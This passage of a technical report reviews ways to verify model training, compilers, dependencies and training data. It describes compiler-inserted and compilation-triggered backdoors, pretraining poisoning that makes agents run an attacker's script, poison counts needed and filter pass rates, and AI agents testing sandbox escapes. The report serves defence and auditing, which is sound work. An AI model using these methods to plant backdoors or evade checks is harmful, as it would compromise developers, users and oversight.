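Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance. They trained with more digits than the finished model needed and rounded the extra ones away after each layer's computation, because rounding differences start in the last digits. This usually makes two GPUs agree, but occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in borderline cases.

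The auditor's weights should then match the trainer's exactly, so comparing digests is enough. Both sides combine their checkpoint digests in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore uses for its log. If the final digests differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat that one stretch of training to see who is right. The method is called "optimistic" because nobody repeats any training unless a customer becomes suspicious.

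The prototype by Srivastava and colleagues produced exact matches between all three types of GPU. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights each time. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, so it used almost none of the logged data.

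A dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use and finds n borderline roundings can use the logs to choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't use this to insert a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues leave open exactly what an attacker could achieve.

Exact replication catches even a ten-neuron edit, but it requires repeating the whole run. A developer could instead compare random segments exactly. This would save money and remove the tolerance, but a single altered segment would be as hard to find as before.

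Self-audits are easier because the developer can use the same type of chip for both runs, and then needs only software that always performs operations in the same order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) measured how much this slows training. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, the slowdown was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with sequences of 8,192, which is small enough to be practical. The slowdown could be greater for larger models, which often split each layer across several GPUs, because the repeatable settings for communication between those GPUs lost at least 64% of the bandwidth. The researchers think a custom routine could avoid this loss. Chips also make occasional silent errors, so an exact check would sometimes raise a false alarm.

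### Training on attested hardware

Attested hardware lets a developer check a run without repeating it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the security company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. AICert relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most modern servers. As the machine starts up, the TPM records digests of the firmware, important system files and the program that loads the operating system. AICert then links these to digests of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM certifies the result.

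The certificate shows that a machine with known software took in these files and produced these weights, but not that the arithmetic was correct. The measurements mostly describe the software when it was loaded, so an attacker who exploits a bug later might leave them unchanged.

Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that AICert worked only for fine-tuning, on public data and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the project had audited it, and that nobody had tested its robustness. These limitations suggest that its certificates fall short of the "irrefutable proof" of a model's origin that they claim. They don't report how much AICert slowed training. The nearest comparison is Atlas, the Intel prototype in the previous section, which slowed training by under 8% on small models.

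Some newer GPUs can run programs in an isolated, attested mode. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this mode reduces performance, and that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that rival countries may not want to rely on a few chip companies, and they estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

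### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement might be that a particular program, applied to a dataset with a known digest, turned one set of weights into another. Software rewrites the computation as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. If the computation was wrong, the chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible. The verifier doesn't have to see the data, repeat the training or trust the trainer's hardware.

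Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training, because every multiplication adds equations. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. Their method trained and audited a similar step in 6 seconds.

Most such systems also work with exact whole numbers, while GPUs round their results. So the developer can either change the training to fit the proof system or prove a computation slightly different from the one that ran.

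Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, took the first option and made the problem smaller by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Their proof shows that the released model was trained from a public starting model, under a declared training program, on data from a dataset with a recorded digest. It can also show that limits on how much data came from each source were respected, without revealing which examples the developer used.

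They report that proving one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two to four days. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. The simplified arithmetic raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2–3%. For comparison, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 250 seconds per step for VeriLoRA, another LoRA system, on a model with 13 billion parameters.

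Proving the training computation is practical for some fine-tuning jobs. But the proof takes the starting model as given, so a backdoor already in that model would carry over to the released model, and the proof would still be valid.

### A proposal for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the pretraining of frontier models. They quote an earlier estimate that proving a whole run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. Their design avoids most of this overhead by proving only random samples.

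Before training, the developer publishes a single digest that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs compute digests of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network records digests of the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of digests for a computation that never took place. Once the records are fixed, the auditor picks some steps and some individual numbers within them. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the chosen numbers are right, including the GPU's rounding.

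The sampling follows the same formula as the check on segments. If 1% of the numbers in an intermediate result are wrong, 4,605 random samples will miss all of them with a probability of

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

But one of these results can contain about 34 million numbers. If only one number is wrong, the same 4,605 samples have about a 0.014% chance of including it.

The paper includes detailed cost figures, but few of them are measurements.

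| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs |
| Total slowdown of training | About 2–10% | Projected for 405 billion parameters |
| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, at a cost of $14,000 | Projected for 405 billion parameters |
| Spot checks on a run of 100,000 steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Projected for 405 billion parameters |
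| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The $326,000 pays for thousands of small checks but full proofs of only ten training steps, so any given step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fully proved.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. They call producing this proof the riskiest part of their plan and say they would have to redesign the plan if they failed. They list twelve other open problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

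Their most immediate use for the system is enforcing legal limits on computing power, and it suits that purpose better than finding backdoors. If a developer secretly trains on α times the declared amount of data, the chance that Q random checks of the training inputs expose it is

1 − α^(−Q)

The auditor needs 7 checks for a 99% chance of detecting added data if the developer doubled the data, 49 if it added 10%, and about 4,600 if it added 0.1%. A few hundred poisoned documents would add far less than 0.1% to a frontier dataset.

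For a developer's own release gate, repeating segments of training on the same type of chip looks like the better option for now. It takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and the developer doesn't need the proof's secrecy because it can already see its own data. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see the data or the weights.

### Faithful training on poisoned data

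None of the three approaches protects against data that was already poisoned when the developer recorded its digest. With the contractor's 300 documents, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor, attested hardware would sign an accurate record of the poisoned dataset, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid because the developer trained the model exactly as it claimed. Aguirre and Millet write that their approach could let a verifier confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but that claim is too broad, since they also acknowledge that the project has yet to address poisoned data.

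Proof of the training computation still makes searching the data more worthwhile. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the successful teams found the cause of the model's behaviour in its training documents, which they could trust were genuine. Without that assurance, an auditor might spend weeks searching a clean dataset when the model had trained on a different one.

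## Trust in compilers, software dependencies and chips

A training run can follow the recorded recipe exactly and still depend on tools that nobody has checked. Compilers turn the training code into machine instructions, and later do the same for the finished model. The code also uses libraries that third parties maintain, and everything runs on chips that the developer usually can't inspect. A fault in any of these can change how a model behaves, even if the source code and dataset are clean.

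### Thompson's compiler attack

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. The standard compiler for the programming language C was written in C, so building a new version required an old one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had used this dependence to hide a backdoor in the Unix operating system.

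1. *Alter a target program.* Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have become suspicious.
2. *Alter new compilers.* He added a second change that took effect whenever the compiler compiled its own source. It inserted both changes into the new compiler.
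3. *Clean the source.* He compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler. He could then delete both changes from the source, because the installed binary would put them back every time someone compiled it.

The third step works because a binary can contain information that its source code lacks. Thompson gave a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the source can define \v as \v, because the installed binary already contains the number. The new source no longer contains the 11, but every later version of the compiler inherits it.

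Thompson got the idea from an Air Force report whose title he couldn't remember. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) attributes the attack to Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, but no AI developer could follow that rule. Ordinary compilers build the operating system, the training library and the program that checks digests. An altered compiler could weaken the digest checker just as Thompson's weakened the login program.

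### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a way to detect Thompson's attack. He described it in a paper and then in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The method needs a second compiler, ideally one that shares no history with the first.

Let S be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its binary, and T the second compiler. A(S) is the binary that A produces from S. Schneier on Security describes the procedure like this.

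1. *Compile the source with both compilers.* This gives X = A(S) and Y = T(S).
2. *Compile it again with the results.* This gives V = X(S) and W = Y(S).
3. *Compare V and W.* They should be identical, bit for bit.

X and Y will usually contain different instructions, because A and T translate code differently. But X and Y come from the same source, so if neither A nor T is compromised, they should do the same thing. Since both are compilers, they should produce the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's attack, it passes the attack to X, and X passes it to V. W comes from T and stays clean, so V and W don't match.

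The comparison is meaningful only if builds are deterministic, meaning that the same compiler always produces the same binary from the same source. If a compiler makes some choices at random or writes the current time into its output, V and W could differ without any attack. The developer has to fix the random seed and remove other sources of variation first, much as it does when repeating a training run.

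The method also assumes that A and T aren't compromised in the same way. T can be malicious, as long as its triggers and effects differ from A's. It can also be extremely slow, since it only has to compile S now and then, so the developer could choose an old compiler from a different kind of machine. A reader of the blog pointed out that the assumption could fail because programmers often build the first version of a new compiler with an existing one, so two apparently unrelated compilers may have a common ancestor.

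A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. If S contains malicious code, V and W will both contain it and still match, so someone has to read the source, although that is much easier than reading the binary. Another reader noted that a malicious build could produce a clean binary for the comparison and then install a different one. The developer should therefore compare the installed file, preferably on a separate machine.

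### Backdoors from an altered model compiler

AI developers also use model compilers, which rearrange a neural network's mathematical operations to run faster on a particular chip. For example, a model compiler might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which saves a step.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied Thompson's first step to these compilers. They altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it added a backdoor to models as it compiled them. The backdoor was absent from the training data, the architecture and the weights. In tests on image and text models, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

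Such a backdoor would pass most of the checks in the previous sections. The weights would match their signed digest, and repeating the training would produce the same clean weights. A scanner that examined the checkpoint would find nothing because the checkpoint wouldn't contain the backdoor. Retraining the model wouldn't help if the developer used the same compiler again.

Ordinary tests are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. The text trigger has just over 22 bits, or about 5 million possibilities, and does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Clifford and colleagues say the text version can fend off "a casual defender". A stronger claim would not be justified, because software could try all 5 million possibilities if a tester somehow knew the trigger's form.

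The researchers also looked for the backdoor in a compiled version of the language model BERT, where it added about 600 lines to a program tens of thousands of lines long. They think a defender who already knew the exact attack could find it, but they consider detection in compiled code intractable in general.

Clifford and colleagues discuss several defences and call none of them sufficient. People could read the compiler's source line by line, but this wouldn't catch a compiler whose binary doesn't match its source. A developer could also run every input twice, once with a little random noise added, and check whether the outputs differ greatly. That doubles the compute needed to serve the model, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. For safety-critical uses, they advise against precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

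The attacker in this experiment has to control at least part of the compiler. They could, for example, contribute code that supports a new chip, but whether this works depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review contributions.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

An attacker who controls the model may not need to tamper with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) made models whose backdoors had no effect until the models were compiled with an official, unmodified compiler. The attack relies on tiny rounding differences that arise when compilers reorder arithmetic.

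They first measured these differences in ordinary models. They compiled three image classifiers with each of three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), for both a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 images through each version. The compiled models' numerical outputs always differed from the originals', but by less than a millionth, and the predicted category never changed.

Chen and colleagues use these results to distinguish three standards for a compiler. Let M be the original model and C the compiled one.

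- *Semantic equivalence:* M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- *Decision equivalence:* M and C give the same top answer for every possible input.
- *Observable decision equivalence:* M and C give the same top answer for every input in a finite sample.

None of the three compilers achieved semantic equivalence. Nobody can directly test decision equivalence, which requires the compiled model to make the same decision as the original on every possible input, because there are too many inputs. A developer that compares the two models on a set of test questions is checking only observable decision equivalence, and could miss a backdoor.

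The main experiment used six image classifiers with the same compilers and hardware. The table shows how often the trigger made a model choose the attacker's category.

| Models | Expected by guessing | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 10 categories | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| Two with 100 categories | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Two with 200 categories | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

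Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. Comparing the models' answers on ordinary images before and after compilation would not have raised suspicion either, because the answers matched at least 99.91% of the time for backdoored models and at least 99.94% for clean ones.

In another test, the researchers made a backdoor that worked with only one combination of compiler and hardware. The trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only about 11% of the time, close to chance, with the same compiler on a CPU or with either of the other compilers. A tester who knew the trigger but used a different compiler or processor would have concluded the model was clean.

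The attack also reached 99% success on two text models, BERT and RoBERTa. But both models sorted text into categories, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters. Fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor, cutting the trigger's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% in three of the image classifiers.

Chen and colleagues then searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for patterns that changed a model's answer after compilation, and found them in 31 models. They call these patterns "natural triggers", which makes them sound more dangerous than they probably are. The search started from images for which the model scored two answers almost equally, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one scored higher. Nobody had chosen the resulting answer, and the patterns were fairly large. Still, the search shows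 that compilers can change the answers of models that nobody has tampered with.

Diverse double-compiling can't solve this problem. Wheeler's method relies on two honest compilers producing programs that behave identically, and model compilers don't meet that standard. A developer could still use the method on the ordinary compiler that built its model compiler. Mathematical proofs that a model compiler is correct don't yet solve the problem either. According to Chen and colleagues, the existing method checks only some of the compiler's steps, and only for logical errors, whereas rounding differences occur even when the logic is right.

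### How Anthropic's compiler bug reached users

The compiler bug that degraded Claude in 2025 also involved rounding, at least initially. It went unnoticed for months because a fix for another problem hid it.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when it should always have picked it. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could use 32 bits for some steps if that was faster, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable.

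As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.2502. One part of the program uses 32 bits and sets 0.2502 as the minimum for staying on the list. Another part stores the same probability in 16 bits, which rounds it to 0.25. The token falls below the minimum, so the program removes it.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

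Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code for that model on 4 September. It removed the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

The company had run its usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trials on small groups before a wider rollout. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the fault.

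Users noticed the bug because it made answers worse. A backdoor inserted by a malicious compiler would presumably affect only the attacker's requests, so other users would have nothing to report.

### PyTorch, xz and Brotli

A dependency is software that a program needs, usually maintained by someone else. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a developer may be running code from people it has never heard of. Three incidents since 2022 show how this can go wrong, and each calls for a different defence.

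In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python packages. It had the same name as a package that PyTorch, a popular library for training models, needed for its nightly builds, which are unfinished versions released every day. The installer chose the public copy over the real one, and the malicious package copied data from the machines that installed it. Clifford and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that supply-chain attacks are a real threat, and note that PyTorch had more than 15 million downloads in a month. Only the nightly builds were affected, so most of those users were not at risk. Developers could have blocked the fake by recording the real package's digest and checking it before installation.

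The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, would have passed that check. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and could publish official releases. A crucial piece of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Rebuilding the release from the repository would have shown a difference, but people might have ignored it because official releases often contain extra files for innocent reasons.

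The 2026 flaw in Brotli, Google's open-source data compression library, appears to have been an honest mistake. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) explains that when the decoder received certain malformed data, it treated the error as a request for more input and kept adding bytes to a buffer that could hold only eight. The extra bytes overwrote other parts of memory, which an attacker could use to crash a program or take control of it.

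OpenAI found the Brotli flaw while testing the defences around its research models. It had paused training after the network incident in September and, for the test, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws in these environments, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

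Google had already corrected the code in February. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* (2026) reports that the engineer described the change only as a way to "detect and report invalid stream earlier". OpenAI said the maintainers had not recognised it as a security fix, and Google released no new version until October. During those eight months, the latest official release had a valid signature and no known vulnerabilities but still contained the flaw, and anyone could read the correction in the public source code and work out what it was for.

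Many programs contain their own copies of Brotli, so updating Brotli itself isn't enough. These programs include Pillow and pyarrow, Python libraries that developers often use to process images and large datasets. A bill of materials that listed these libraries but not their contents would have omitted Brotli. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports a security company's advice to rebuild affected programs, restart them and confirm that the running versions have the fix.

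The flaw is dangerous only when a program decompresses data that an attacker controls. Many web crawlers do this, because websites often send pages in Brotli's format. In principle, someone could have set up a malicious page and, when an AI company's crawler downloaded it, taken over the machine that collects training data. There is no public evidence that this happened, and an attack would have required a suitable version of the decoder. Researchers who took over a vulnerable copy of Node.js, a popular system for running web software, needed several attempts. But Help Net Security also reports that attackers had begun using a published exploit by late October.

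### What attestation can measure in firmware and chips

Thompson chose a compiler for his demonstration but said he could have used a lower-level program, such as the microcode that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. He expected a well-placed bug there to be almost impossible to detect.

Attestation can now provide some evidence about firmware, the software built into a machine's components. As the machine starts, each program computes the digest of the next one before running it. The TPM, the security component that AICert relies on, combines these digests into a single value r. If d is the digest of the next program, it calculates

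r_new = H(r_old ∘ d)

where H and ∘ again mean computing a digest and joining strings. Changing, skipping or reordering a program changes the final value. The TPM signs this value, and a verifier compares it with the one that the approved firmware should produce.

This can expose a machine with modified firmware or an old version with known flaws. But it doesn't show that the approved version is safe. If the manufacturer's own firmware contains a backdoor, every machine will report the expected value. Like AICert's measurements, the digests can also miss an attack on a program that is already running. The verifier also has to trust the first program the machine runs, because that program computes the first digest.

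A chip's circuits are even harder to check because they aren't a file, so they have no digest. A certificate can show that a chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer, but it can't show that the chip multiplies correctly or that nobody altered the design before production.

A developer can apply Wheeler's idea by running the same computation on chips from different manufacturers. Anthropic's engineers used a similar approach on their compiler bug, writing a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors, which helped show that the fault was on the TPU side. Rounding makes this comparison less precise for a whole model. The exact replication method in the previous section deals with rounding, but its tests used three types of NVIDIA GPU, which might share a design flaw.

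### Comparing the served model with the checkpoint

Developers should run their release tests on the served model, using the same compiler, settings and type of chip that users will get. Testing only the checkpoint would miss both kinds of compiler backdoor, even if the tests contained the trigger. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and a good result on one is little evidence about compiler faults on another. Faults can also depend on batch size or numerical precision. Three types of chip, four batch sizes and two levels of precision would already require 24 test configurations.

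Benchmark scores are a poor way to find such faults. Suppose a compiler bug corrupts 1% of a model's answers, and the model recovers in four cases out of five. Its score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the model normally scores 80%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

Comparing the served model directly with a reference copy works much better. The reference copy runs the original checkpoint using simple, slow software, preferably with a different compiler on a different type of chip. Both process the same text, and software compares the probabilities they give each possible next token. If 1% of the served model's computations are faulty, 300 independent prompts have about a 95% chance of triggering at least one fault.

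The comparison has to allow for honest rounding. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reference copy's scores for its two leading tokens, and suppose rounding changes any score by at most ε. At worst, s₁ falls by ε and s₂ rises by ε, so rounding can change which of them comes first only if

s₁ − s₂ ≤ 2ε

If ε is 0.01 and the leading token is ahead by 0.5, rounding can't explain why the served model ranks the other token higher. The developer has to estimate ε from ordinary runs. An estimate that is too high can hide small faults, and one that is too low will cause false alarms. Deliberate compression also changes the scores, usually by more than rounding does, so the reference copy should use the same quantised weights as the served model. The developer then has to compare those weights with the original checkpoint separately.

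The developer also needs to repeat the comparison after release, because a routine update to the compiler or a library can introduce a new fault. Anthropic's bug affected models that had been in use for months. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

None of these checks will find a backdoor if the test prompts don't contain the trigger. The served model and the reference copy would give matching outputs on every prompt, however many the developer tried.

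The developer can get round this by replaying a random sample of real requests through the reference copy and comparing the two copies' outputs, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. The chance of catching the attacker follows the same formula as for random checks on training segments.

If the developer replays 1% of requests, it has a 63% chance of catching an attacker who uses the trigger 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one who uses it once. It also learns about the backdoor only after someone has used it. Replaying 1% of requests would add at least 1% to the cost of serving, and probably more because the reference copy is slower, but it is much cheaper than running every input twice. Software could compare the outputs without showing anyone the text, although investigating a mismatch would probably mean reading the conversation.

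Comparison with the reference copy can reveal a fault only if the reference copy doesn't have the same fault, so it would miss one introduced by a compromised compiler that built both copies. It would also miss a backdoor in the weights, because both copies would have it.

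## Trust in training data

A dataset's digest can show that a model trained on exactly the recorded bytes, but not who wrote the text or what a model will learn from it.

Large image datasets often contain only web addresses, and each developer downloads the images itself, so the images can change after the list is published. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which found that an attacker could have spent about $60 on expired domains and replaced 0.01% of the images in either one. The list wouldn't change, so its digest would still match. A digest of each image would reveal the swap, but only if someone had computed it before the attacker bought the domain.

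### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look safe. Poisoning 0.1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data, for example, would take 33 billion tokens.

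The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

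The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Three document counts are too few to locate the threshold precisely. It could be 110 documents for one model size and 240 for another. But in the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents. This is better evidence that the threshold is nearly constant.

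Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviour. When they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

The figure of 250 may not apply to a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 127 times as much text as the largest model in these experiments. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, so a single number is unlikely to hold for every run. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points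 out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking data.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In their language-switching experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Harmful actions and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the total. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to download and run an attacker's script when they encountered a trigger.

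One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, and such paths could easily exist on that company's machines already.

| Parameters | Attack success with the rare string | Attack success with the file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
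| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The attack also needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor, since 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts for the largest model. That was a single run, and another with 20 times as many documents reached only 0.8%, so chance evidently has a large effect at this level. Hu and colleagues didn't try smaller amounts of poison with the file path, the more effective trigger.

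The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on capability tests, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger. The backdoor also had little effect until fine-tuning taught the models the format of a conversation. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed it, even if the tests included the trigger.

The file path trigger is easier for a tester to set off. The targeted company would probably activate the backdoor if it used the agent on its own machines before release. That would be a useful test in a sandbox without internet access, but on an ordinary work computer the attack would already have succeeded.

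Later training removed much more of the poison's effect in experiments by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the smallest and largest models both preferred the favoured company about 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning on clean data, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

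Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models, while in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger models kept more of it. The difference may come from what each team planted. Fine-tuning data includes many questions that ask for a fair comparison, which could weaken a general preference. It rarely includes a secret trigger, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor, though it may well remove cruder propaganda.

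### Searching for 250 documents

Suppose a dataset of 500 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read a million documents chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/500,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

At one minute per document, this would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. A 95% chance would require about six million documents and 50 years.

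The reviewers also have to recognise the poison when they see it. If they recognise a fraction r of the poisoned documents they read, their chance of finding any falls to

1 − e^(−0.5r)

This is 22% if they recognise half of them and 5% if they recognise one in ten. Gibberish would be easy to spot, but a plausible paragraph with one false statement would not.

Software can scan all 500 million documents, but it makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find errors deliberately planted in text and code. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of clean documents would still flag 50,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

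A developer can discard 50,000 documents out of 500 million without reading them. The filter also doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have defeated it. Hu and colleagues argue that filters must find nearly all the poison, which is true if the attacker can easily add more. But a filter that removes 99% of the poison would force the attacker to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through, and someone might notice so many.

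### What gets past the filters

An outsider can't choose which pages a crawler collects or which ones survive the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how much this protects a model from an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. They calculated

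P(included) = P(can post) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

where each probability assumes success at the earlier stages.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

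Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take around 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

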